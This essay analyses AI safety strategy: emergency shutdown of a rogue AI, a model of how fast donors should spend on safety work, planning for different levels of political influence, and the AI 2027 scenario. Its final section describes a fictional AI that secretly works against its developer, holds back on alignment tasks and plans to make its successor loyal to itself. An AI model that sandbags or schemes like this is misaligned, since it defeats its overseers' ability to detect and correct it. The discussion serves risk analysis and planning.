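The bottom row is a real possibility. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice, against an AI system that had spread around the world. One is shutting down the internet, which would severely disrupt essential services and would probably be incomplete because the internet has so many alternative routes. A drastic measure also has to reduce the AI system's ability to threaten people more than it reduces people's ability to fight back. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable,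 and that countries should coordinate before a crisis and put most weight on preventing one.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, so the paper's findings don't count against them. But local measures can also do harm. Members of Congress are promoting bills that would make developers build in a means of shutdown, while ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes an executive at the security company Illumio who warns that losing a model could disrupt businesses' work overnight. Small companies may suffer most because many rely on the same few models. More selective controls would help. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency a company's entire account.

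Gruetzemacher's main reply to the objection is that the harm from a shutdown depends on preparation. If backup supplies and manual procedures cut the harm from a broad shutdown from 10 to 5, the evidence needed falls from 50% to 25%. Leaders who expect the country to cope are also more likely to give the order in time. The preparation could be useful even if the worst never happens, because damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life, as Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*.

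This reply is right in principle, but nobody has shown how far preparation could reduce the harm from losing power or networks across a whole country. Researchers have studied how to feed people after such a catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher reports that no state has acted on their findings. A low estimate of the harm may also leave out how long the shutdown lasts. If starting the shutdown does 1 unit of harm, each day after that adds 0.2, and neutralising the threat takes 20 days, the total is 5 units and the original 5% threshold rises to 25%. Faster ways to verify that a system is safe to reconnect would shorten the shutdown and make it easier to justify.

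Less disruptive shutdowns could also be easier to abuse. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* points out that many US states' emergency laws, written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, could give a governor sweeping powers over AI. It argues that governors should need objective, verifiable findings before using such powers, and that a company's internal warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny. That standard is much stricter than a 5% chance. Both standards can coexist if companies stop their own systems on weak evidence, while governments need strong evidence before interrupting systems run by others.

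Time limits are harder to reconcile with containment. In 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. A limit like this protects people from a governor who won't give up emergency powers. But if the declaration expires while responders are still looking for surviving copies of an AI system, the law would lift containment too early. Responders would need to show legislators the evidence on neutralisation before day 21.

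## A spending model in which influence over AI development decays

Emergency plans, safety research and contacts in government require funding years before anyone needs them, and the donors who fund this work must decide how much to spend now and how much to save. Donors who spend too slowly may still have most of their money invested when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, while those who spend too fast may have none left.

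*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, models this decision. In the model, money buys influence, which comes in degrees and decays over time, whereas the calculations about the point of no return assumed that people either have influence or don't. Cook and Corlouer concluded that donors should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI safety each year, and up to 35% in some cases. At the time, donors were spending at most 3%.

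### Money, research and influence

In the model, a single funder controls all the money the AI safety community has set aside. The funder manages three stocks, meaning quantities that build up or run down over time.

Money, M, starts at $4 billion. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% in the long run. Research, R, is the community's ability to make AGI go well if it had complete control over the system. It includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence, I, is the community's degree of control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal connections or laws it has helped to pass.

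With the model's default guesses, money and research change according to

dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

where r is the growth rate of savings, and x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence, in millions of dollars. Research loses only 3% of its value a year as it becomes outdated or people forget it.

### How influence grows and wears off

The equation for influence has more parts:

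dI/dt = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c(t) − 0.25I

The first factor, x_I^0.2, represents diminishing returns. Doubling the budget increases the growth of influence by only 15% (2^0.2 = 1.15). Cook and Corlouer chose a low exponent because the cost of buying influence varies widely, from about $100,000 a year for one community organiser to $100 million a year for investing in an AI company to gain a say in its decisions.

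The second factor, I^0.3, makes influence easier to get for those who already have some, because people trust them and invite them to meetings. Doubling existing influence makes new spending 23% more effective. The range of plausible exponents also includes negative values, because others may grow suspicious of a group that is gathering power.

The third factor, c(t), represents competition. As more groups try to influence AI developers, and more developers appear, the same budget has less effect. The factor starts at 1 in 2015, the year the large donor Open Philanthropy made its first grants in this area. It falls to 0.9 in 2017 and 0.6 in 2022, and eventually approaches a floor of 0.02.

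The last term, −0.25I, represents the decay of influence. For example, a donor with close contacts at the leading AI company can lose influence when another company overtakes it. At a decay rate of 0.25 a year, influence halves every 2.8 years if nobody adds to it.

| Years without spending | Influence left | Research left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 97% |
| 2.8 | 50% | 92% |
| 5 | 29% | 86% |
| 10 | 8% | 74% |

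The equation has separate terms for decay, which erodes old influence, and competition, which makes new influence harder to buy. But growth in the number of AI companies contributes to both, so anyone who estimates the two figures separately may count its effect twice.

Competition has a much larger effect than one would expect from the figures. Influence holds steady when purchases equal decay. If c halves, x_I^0.2 has to double, and because the exponent is so low, that takes 32 times as much money (2^5). Doubling the decay rate has the same effect. When c reaches its floor of 0.02, maintaining a given level of influence would cost about 24 million times what it cost in 2022. Cook and Corlouer's description of influence at the floor as 50 times more expensive than in 2015 is true only in the sense that a fixed budget buys a fiftieth as much.

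Influence returns in this model only if the funder buys it back. Suppose the funder has spent a constant sum for so long that purchases balance decay, then stops for five years and starts again at the old rate. If c stays constant, the equation gives

i^0.7 = 1 − 0.583 × e^(−0.175t)

where i is influence as a share of its old level and t is the number of years since spending resumed. Influence takes about 8 years to return to 80% of its old level and 12 years to reach 90%. If c has meanwhile slipped from 0.6 to 0.5 and stays there, the old budget never restores more than 77%, and a full recovery would take two and a half times as much money. No election, scandal or accident can restore influence for free.

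### From preparedness to the chance of success

Research is of little use if AI developers ignore it, and influence is of little use to people who don't know what to ask for. The model therefore combines the two stocks into a single figure called preparedness:

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The weights make research somewhat more important. The exponent, ρ, determines how easily one stock can replace the other. With ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and with a very negative ρ the scarcer one limits the result. The default of 0.3 reflects a belief that AI safety is mainly a technical problem but that solving it in practice requires influencing developers.

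The chance that AGI goes well, if it arrives at a time when preparedness is S, follows an S-shaped curve:

Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance, and l sets the steepness of the curve. (The version on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website leaves out the division, which would make every probability greater than 1.) Extra preparedness helps most near S₀ and very little far above or below it.

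Suppose a community has 40 units each of research and influence, S₀ is 40 and l is 0.1, so its chance of success is 50%. If it stops spending for five years, research falls to 34 units, influence to 11 and preparedness to 23, and the chance of success drops to 16%. If only research decayed, the chance would still be 42%. (The 40 units are invented, but the other figures are the model's own.)

Finally, the funder wants the spending schedule that makes this total as large as possible:

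U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t, so the integral averages the chance of success over all possible arrival dates. The last factor discounts later successes by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might make the work pointless before AGI arrives. A permanent loss of influence at a rate of 0.02 a year would give the same factor.

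### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer solved the model numerically for nine cases, with three levels of difficulty and three median dates for AGI. In the medium case, AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 10% chance of going well. These are the approximate shares of capital that the funder should have spent each year between 2022 and 2030, with ranges where the paper gives more than one figure:

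| Difficulty | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

About half the money goes to influence in each case, though this share falls after 2030 as competition raises the price of influence. Greater difficulty makes it better to spend faster if AGI is close, but slower if AGI is decades away, because savings then have time to grow.

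The best schedule does 5% to 15% better than spending only what the savings earn. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, split equally between research and influence, it does 39% better in the most favourable case (medium difficulty, 2030) and less than 2% better in the least favourable (hard, 2050). These are relative gains, so a 39% improvement might raise the chance of success from 20% to 28%. The gains of 15% to 50% over the community's likely spending reported in the paper's summary are larger than most of the nine cases support.

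A month later, Cook added a version that draws nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges, to find spending rates that work reasonably well across many possibilities. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates were still above what donors were spending, but the case for spending 30% or more a year depends on being fairly sure that AGI is near.

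The model can also include a final warning, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm. After it, the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can quickly spend part of the remaining money. If the warning comes six months ahead and the funder can spend 10% of the money, total utility U is 36% higher than with no warning. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it is 56% higher. The prospect of a warning also makes it better to spend faster beforehand. This may be because a warning has a similar effect to starting with more money, which also favours faster spending.

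### When to bet on early or late AI

A funder who expects AGI around 2050 might still do best to spend heavily now, as if AGI were coming much sooner. Cook and Corlouer find that this can be the best strategy when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either decays quickly or quickly becomes more expensive. Their example uses a median AGI date of 2050, medium difficulty and a ρ close to zero.

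The funder in this example starts with much less influence than research, after allowing for how much each matters. If influence decays fast, most of it would be gone within a few years and research couldn't make up for the loss, so the community would be unprepared if AGI arrived early. Keeping influence at a useful level until 2050 could cost more than the funder will ever have. The funder can most easily afford enough influence in the next few years, and spending then helps mainly if AGI arrives early. This option is also available only now, because nobody can buy influence later at 2022 prices.

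The argument is weaker if research can replace influence, because the funder can then build up research that will still be useful decades later. Betting on late AGI instead makes sense when success is almost impossible soon but achievable after decades of work. In the paper's example, AGI probably arrives around 2030, AGI in 2022 would have only a 0.1% chance of going well, and research substitutes fairly well for influence. The funder then saves for the less likely futures in which AGI arrives late enough for the work to be done. This strategy also requires a low discount rate, and influence must either stay affordable or not be very important. Cook and Corlouer found few cases like this.

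### What a better forecast is worth

Because the best spending schedule depends heavily on when AGI arrives, better forecasts should be valuable. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared two forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who was almost sure of one, then became almost sure of the other and changed the spending schedule to match, gained either about 20% or 35% to 40%, depending on which forecast came first.

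The post is inconsistent about which change of mind is worth more. Its summary says people gain more by switching from the later date to the earlier one, but its analysis says people who are wrongly confident in the earlier date have the most to gain. For most donors, the more useful finding is that shifting their confidence by less than 10 percentage points gains almost nothing, and even moving from 40% to 60% makes little difference.

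The dates are now outdated. In October 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. The forecasters, who include Kokotajlo, put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

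These forecasts have moved quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the same group, reported that the group's views had hardly changed and that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the speed in its earlier AI 2027 scenario. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz thinks its arrival in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical, citing data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply. But slower forecasts can also be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly every group except AI company leaders had underestimated progress over the previous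 18 months.

The cases with a 2030 median are now the closest of the nine to these forecasts, but even they may put AGI too late. If AGI were a year away, decay would barely matter, because 78% of the influence bought today would remain. The speed at which money turns into influence would matter more. In the equation, money buys influence immediately, but *We need unhobbled donors* points out that organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies. It concludes that giving too early is a much smaller mistake for donors than giving too late.

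Mowshowitz adds that a plan is also bad if it fails when events take longer than expected. A funder that spent everything by the end of 2027 because of this year's forecasts would have 29% of the influence it bought left at the end of 2032, and no money to buy more. The November forecasts are a weaker signal than the model's final warning because forecasters still disagree about the date by years.

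### Guesses, other funders and delay

The model has about 40 inputs that users can set. Cook guessed the defaults after thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more", and Corlouer does not necessarily endorse them. Cook's plausible range for the decay rate is 0.15 to 3 a year, so influence might take anywhere from 12 weeks to almost five years to halve. At the fastest rate, little of it would remain after a year. The solving method also isn't guaranteed to find the best spending schedule.

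Philip Trammell, an economist who has built his own models of when philanthropists should spend, thought the approach was largely right for someone who controls all the money. But he thought the errors in this version were large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable. One error concerns the final warning. Cook and Corlouer assume that spending on influence is less effective in the last-minute rush, so they lower its exponent from 0.2 to 0.1. But whether a lower exponent reduces the effect of spending depends on the unit in which money is measured.

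Suppose the funder spends $100 million a year. Measured in millions, the spending factor falls from 100^0.2 = 2.5 to 100^0.1 = 1.6, as intended. Measured in billions, it rises from 0.1^0.2 = 0.63 to 0.1^0.1 = 0.79, so the same money becomes more effective only because the units changed.

Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after a warning, and that lowering the exponent has the intended effect because the model measures money in millions. In a future version, he planned to keep the exponent the same and multiply the result by a constant instead. His reply is a good defence of the nine main cases, but not of the figures of 36% and 56%, because their size still depends on an arbitrary choice of unit and Cook later said he had not recalculated with a corrected method.

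Trammell also objects to the model's assumption of a single funder. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how other donors and AI companies will react, which turns the problem into a game with several players that soon becomes too complicated to solve. Cook answered that donors worried about AI share a goal, and that their work mostly doesn't change how AI companies behave. The second claim is somewhat at odds with a model in which donors spend about half their money on influencing AI companies.

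Donors are also less united than the model assumes. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists several with their own priorities, such as Jaan Tallinn, whose interests include off-switches and speed limits for AI. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) says its main donor sometimes declines promising grants, for example to conservative groups working on AI policy. It argues that other donors therefore have a "narrow window" in which their money can make an unusually large difference. Coefficient Giving has an interest in attracting more donors, but a single-funder model can't represent grants that one donor declines and another could fund.

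AI companies may also adjust in response to safety work and its funding, and *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that people should account for this when judging either. The concern applies mainly to work that is commercially useful to the companies, and much less to work aimed specifically at existential risk.

The model also leaves out research by anyone outside the community, which Cook and Corlouer think is probably its biggest weakness. Another reader doubted that spending could rise so far without doing harm, for example by giving donors a reputation for wasting money. The model rules this out because extra spending always helps at least a little.

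In the model, the funder also can't change when AGI arrives, however much influence it has. Cook and Corlouer defended this assumption by arguing that donors could do little to delay AGI, especially if it was coming soon. The assumption looks weaker now that the leading companies are themselves discussing slowing down. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes a second essay on pacing frontier AI by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a measure of progress that OpenAI proposed partly for that purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats the date of superintelligence as a choice. He finds that under many assumptions it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

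Even a short delay could be valuable. If 1,000 people work on AI safety, one extra week adds about 19 person-years of work. Cook and Corlouer expect that the funder should spend relatively more on influence if it could lengthen the final warning. Letting influence postpone AGI itself might have a similar effect, though they doubt it would change the results much if AGI is near. It would also make decay more harmful, since donors who had lost their influence could no longer delay AGI.

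### Adding sudden loss and recovery

All three stocks change smoothly in the main model. This soon proved unrealistic for money. The starting figure drew on an estimate that effective altruist donors had $32.3 billion, including Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after the paper came out. Later that month, Cook added a random version of the model in which savings can fall sharply. Cook and Corlouer also suggest letting new donors arrive at random times, but they propose nothing similar for influence.

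The simplest way to add sudden changes would be to multiply influence by an access variable, A, which is 1 while decision-makers are listening and 0 otherwise. Influence could then return without anyone buying it. With the earlier loss and recovery rates of 0.1 and 0.2 a year, people have access two-thirds of the time. Permanent loss would be a third state, in which A stays at 0.

Replacing these jumps with an average would sometimes give the wrong answer. With S₀ at 40 and l at 0.1, a community with 40 units each of research and influence has a 35% chance of success if its access switches on and off, and almost the same chance, 36%, if it keeps a constant two-thirds of its influence. With 60 units of each, the chance is 60% with switching access and 76% with constant influence. The better prepared the community is, the more the average understates what it would lose if AGI arrived while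 its access was off.

The funder would also need a different kind of plan. Cook and Corlouer calculate one spending schedule in advance, which works because the only possible surprise is the arrival of AGI or of a final warning. If access can disappear and return, the best spending next year depends on what happens this year, so the plan has to be a rule that covers every combination of money, research, influence and access, which is much harder to compute. Computing it would also require estimates of the rates at which access is lost and regained, and of whether spending during a loss achieves anything or shortens the loss.

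The model's treatment of competition would also need revising, because c(t) can only fall. After a serious incident, companies and governments may be unusually willing to listen, as OpenAI was when it let outside researchers onto its premises after July 2026. For a while, the same budget might buy more influence than before. A donor who expected such moments would have a reason to keep some money in reserve.

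## Planning for the futures in which one still has influence

A donor who keeps money in reserve for the months after an incident is betting that somebody will listen then. Some people worried about AI go further. They assume they will have influence and plan only for futures in which they do, an approach called conditioning on influence.

### Playing to your outs

People often call this "playing to your outs". In card games, an out is a card that would turn a losing position into a win. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a 2022 post by Jeffrey Ladish, takes the phrase from the game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind does better to work out which draws could still win the game and plan for one of them, however unlikely, because trying to limit the damage on each turn almost always ends in defeat.

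The post replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thought humanity was very likely doomed and proposed that people try to "die with dignity". He meant that they should keep improving the odds of survival, even if those odds were tiny. Ladish agreed with the strategy but found the slogan depressing, and thought someone looking for outs would stay motivated without pretending the odds were good.

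There is also a mathematical reason to ignore hopeless futures. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, a security expert explains that good work tends to multiply the odds of success, not add a fixed number of percentage points. If the odds against a badly run project are a million to one, advice that makes success five times likelier only improves them to 200,000 to one. If a project has a 15% chance of success, multiplying its odds by five raises that chance to 47%. The same help adds about 80,000 times as much to the better project's chance of success. The chance of success follows the same S-shaped curve as in Cook and Corlouer's model, so help also adds little when success is already almost certain.

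Several commenters on Ladish's post pointed out a weakness in the comparison with cards. Magic players can often identify their outs, but nobody knows all the ways AI development could still go well. One out may be that the next few years go better than expected, in which case sensible, ordinary moves would beat a desperate gamble. Ladish accepts that outs are hard to find, and advises people who have none to look for some rather than bet everything on one clever scheme.

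### Weighting each future by the difference one can make

The alternative is to weight every future by its probability times the difference a plan would make there. A future in which people can do little then gets a small weight instead of none.

Suppose a group is campaigning for AI regulation, and the public's appetite for regulation, x, will turn out to be somewhere between 0 and 10. Low values are more likely, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at 10. The campaign makes the most difference around 5. Far below that, any law will be too weak, and far above it, governments will act without being pushed. If the chance of an adequate law follows an S-shaped curve centred on 5, the campaign's leverage is the slope of that curve:

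leverage(x) ∝ e^(−(x − 5)/1.5) / (1 + e^(−(x − 5)/1.5))²

weight(x) ∝ (10 − x) × leverage(x)

Leverage peaks at 5, but the weight peaks at about 4.2 because lower values are more likely. The range from 4 to 6 has a 20% probability and accounts for 35% of the campaign's expected effect, so a group that prepares only for that range ignores almost two-thirds of the expected effect. Most of the neglected effect is on the pessimistic side. Values below 2 account for 16% of the total and values above 8 for only 2%, although leverage is the same at both ends.

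### Three plans compared

The same method can compare plans for different levels of influence. Suppose people will have strong influence over AI development with probability 0.2, weak influence with probability 0.5 and none with probability 0.3. Plan X is a detailed international treaty, plan Y is a cheap safety measure that companies would adopt under mild pressure, and plan Z trains staff and builds backup systems for regaining control. The table shows how many percentage points each plan adds to the chance of a good outcome. All the numbers are invented.

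| Plan | Strong influence (0.2) | Weak influence (0.5) | No influence (0.3) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.7 |

Someone who plans only for strong influence will choose X, which has the largest single number in the table. Weighting favours Y. Conditioning on having at least some influence also favours Y, with 3.3 points against 2.9 for X, but it gives Z only 0.7. This makes Z look nearly worthless, though its true expected gain is not far behind the others.

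Z does badly because the advice to plan for futures in which one's actions matter is ambiguous. In the no-influence column, people have lost control by the decisive moment, but what they did beforehand still makes a difference. They could also still succeed by regaining control. People overlook this possibility if they ask how much influence they will have at the decisive moment, when they should ask how much difference today's work will make.

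The choice between X and Y is close. If the chance of no influence stays at 0.3 and the chance of strong influence is s, X gains 10s and Y gains 2.1 + s, so X is better only when s is above 23%. The example assumes 20%, and nobody can estimate political influence to within three percentage points. But a wrong estimate does less harm with Y, which gains between 2.1 and 2.8 points for any possible s, while X gains anywhere from 0 to 7. Z becomes the best plan once the chance of no influence passes 39%, if strong and weak influence keep their relative likelihoods. People who cannot agree on such probabilities at all need a different way to choose.

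Considering only the strong-influence futures also hides the harm a plan does in the others. If pushing for the treaty angered governments and made the weak-influence futures 2 points worse, X's expected gain would fall to 1.0, the lowest of the three. A planner who considered only strong influence would still calculate a gain of 10. One commenter on Ladish's post worried about this kind of mistake because a reckless plan can look rational to someone who assumes there is no other way to win, and doing great damage is easier than solving the problem.

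### Assumptions that pile up

Yudkowsky's dialogue gives a sharper warning. Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods, and she learns that its approach to security is hopeless. She suggests assuming that the approach isn't hopeless, since otherwise she can't win. The expert replies that somebody might do this once in a lifetime, but doing it more than once is "sheer madness".

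Suppose each convenient assumption has a 30% chance of being true, independently of the others. A planner who makes one assumption is preparing for 30% of possible futures, and a planner who makes five is preparing for about one in 400. The plan may be excellent for those futures, but the planner hires people, spends money and interprets the news as if the others did not exist. Someone who has dismissed a future is also unlikely to notice when it becomes easier to influence.

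Critics find a similar problem in AI companies' safety plans, in which each step often depends on a further condition. Google's plan of April 2025 depends on at least eight conditions. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all eight would hold is 43%. At 80% each, it would be 17%.

These figures may be too pessimistic, because conditions often hold or fail together and Google's plan has a second line of defence in case the first fails. Any ambitious plan needs several things to go right. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who first dismissed one such plan because it needed too many unlikely events, then decided that this reflected how hard the problem was.

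Companies can at least state what their plans assume. A 2025 plan on Anthropic's alignment blog argues that ordinary attempts to align early AGI could plausibly fail, but that existing techniques can probably work, at least under ideal circumstances. It is therefore a plan for the middle of the success curve, where the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless. Because the assumptions are written down, outsiders can check them and prepare for the futures in which they are false.

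The usual remedy is to add routes to success that depend on different conditions. With three independent routes, each with a 43% chance of working, there is an 82% chance that at least one works. But routes that look independent may all require that people still have influence. If there is a 70% chance that they will, the chance that at least one route works drops to 57%. A fourth route of the same kind would add less than 6 points. A recovery plan for the remaining 30% of futures would add as much with only a 19% chance of working.

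### Greenblatt's plans for different levels of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July 2026 incident, proposed plans for different levels of influence in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He orders them by how much political will they need, and adds a Plan E for when there is almost none.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety |
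|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, under strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power | No lead set aside |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most, whereas somebody who planned only for the most hopeful future would work on Plan A. Under Plan E, the main task is to create more political will.

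The AI Futures Project's later *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt wrote in 2026 with Kokotajlo and four others, recommends a slowdown that the United States and China can verify. It uses similar letters for its plans, though the definitions differ somewhat. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports more detailed odds, including the chance that five of the authors, Greenblatt among them, give each plan of happening. The outcome estimates come from one of the five, Eli Lifland, who has little confidence in the exact numbers.

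| Plan in *AI 2040* | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme to gain time | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead | 10–20% | 40% |
| D: race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 25–50% | 25% |

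These figures help explain why Greenblatt recommends working on the less hopeful plans. Plan D has a probability of between 0.25 and 0.5, so a measure that improves the outcome by 1 point under Plan D adds between 0.25 and 0.5 points in expectation. The same improvement under Plan A adds between 0.03 and 0.15 points. If the two improvements are equally hard to achieve, work on Plan D is therefore between 1.7 and 17 times as valuable.

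The calculation is different for work that changes which plan happens. On Lifland's estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A adds 0.47 points to the chance of avoiding takeover, while moving it from D to C adds 0.15. Political work aimed at Plan A is therefore better unless Plan C is at least three times easier to bring about. Lifland's estimates imply a 28% risk of takeover even under Plan A, four times Greenblatt's figure. Lifland averages over good and bad attempts at the plan, which may explain part of the gap.

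### When political will changes

Each of Greenblatt's five plans assumes a given level of political will, and none is built around will that falls and later returns. His later work with Thomas Larsen, his co-author on *AI 2040*, considers how will might rise. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a company following Plan C should use its AI systems to make Plans A and B more likely, for instance by developing technology to verify an international agreement and showing governments the risks. Making those plans more likely matters because Greenblatt and Larsen think takeover is arguably the most likely result of Plan C.

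Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a stranger option, though they doubt that any company would agree to it. The leading company would stop improving its AI and let rivals overtake it. It could then put all its resources into safety, and its sacrifice would signal to governments that it was seriously worried. The company would give up direct influence over the most advanced systems in the hope of making others more willing to act.

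Political will can also weaken after a plan has begun. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to *AI 2040*, argues that the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the agreement collapses. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Alexander concludes that governments should get what they need from an AI agreement within a decade or two.

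That is sensible, but it treats the collapse of an agreement as the end of the plan. Governments can sometimes revive an agreement, just as they can regain the will to act, so keeping inspectors trained and negotiators in contact during a breakdown could matter a great deal. The breakdown could still be disastrous if somebody builds a dangerous system during it.

Some changes of plan are much harder than others. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperative development, a global moratorium and a strategy in which one country seeks a decisive advantage. Countries that start by cooperating can later switch to either of the other strategies, but a country that starts by seeking an advantage will find switching far harder, because acting alone and racing its rivals undermine cooperation. For example, a government that has followed Plan B in *AI 2040* and sabotaged China's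 AI programme will struggle to negotiate Plan A with China. A plan with a slightly lower expected gain may be better if it keeps more of the other plans available.

Greenblatt, a supporter of Plan A whom Zvi quotes, argues that even a partial or badly executed version would help and could develop into a better one. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts Plan A would work, but thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop AI development altogether.

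### The case for specialising

Each person does not need to prepare for every future. Treaty verification and emergency response each take years to learn, and someone who divides their time between them may never be much use at either. Ladish thinks any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and that it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others seem unlikely. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning, because a person can work on an unlikely future without believing that it will happen.

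A community can then spread its specialists across several futures. Suppose the gains in the table for plans X, Y and Z are what each plan would achieve with the community's whole budget, and that a quarter of the budget achieves half as much. If the plans' gains can be added together, the best split gives 33% of the money to X, 43% to Y and 24% to Z, the plan with the lowest expected gain. The expected gain from this split is 3.5 points, compared with 2.3 if all the money goes to Y. However, if a plan achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size, splitting the money could waste all of it.

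Specialists can also hinder each other's work. One commenter on Ladish's post imagined a hundred people with no shared leadership, all playing to their own outs and often working against each other. For example, a public campaign against an AI company could lead the company's managers to stop trusting its safety team. Communities that divide their efforts among different strategies need some agreement about which projects would damage others.

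Preparing for an unlikely future makes the most sense when the work stays useful over time, as a draft agreement does but personal contacts in government do not. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. If Friedman is right, detailed work on Plan A may be worthwhile even at odds of 3% to 15%.

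## Scenario exercises about losing control: AI 2027 and RAND's Robot Insurgency

To prepare for an unlikely future, people have to picture it in enough detail to see who would need to do what. In the three-state model, a recoverable loss of control becomes permanent with probability 0.10 a year, and that one figure covers everything from a missed alert to a president who refuses a treaty. The writer of a scenario has to specify who makes the decisions, what they know and which options they still have. This can show that two sensible responses are incompatible, or that a plan depends on someone who would be unreachable, but it can't show how likely any of these events are. A role-played exercise adds people who make choices under time pressure, though they know that bad choices won't cause real deaths.

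### How people lose influence in *AI 2027*

The best-known written scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two colleagues published in April 2025. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would most plausibly come next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies. Their first ending was human extinction, and they then wrote a more hopeful one that branches off late in the story.

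AI 2027 follows a fictional US company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI models to help build the next. Outsiders lose influence early. In January 2027 only OpenBrain's inner circle, a few dozen officials and some Chinese spies know what the new model, Agent-2, can do. In February China steals a copy, so nobody in the United States can withdraw the model any longer. The president considers nationalising OpenBrain but decides against it. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to the British government's testing institute before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the institute sees nothing. In July rival companies call for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then it has too much support in the White House.

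People at OpenBrain lose influence because they are no longer needed. By June most of the staff have nothing useful to add, although research would still slow by half without them. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better than any human at AI research, and Agent-4 handles the company's cybersecurity. Agent-4 is secretly working against the company and plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

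In AI 2027, officials and OpenBrain agree in August on an emergency system for shutting down data centres where anything suspicious turns up. Something suspicious is found a month later, but nobody tries to use the system.

### Six votes to four

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers notice that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back. Probes, which look for signs of particular thoughts inside a model, keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, but they also raise false alarms. In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo by the researchers, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

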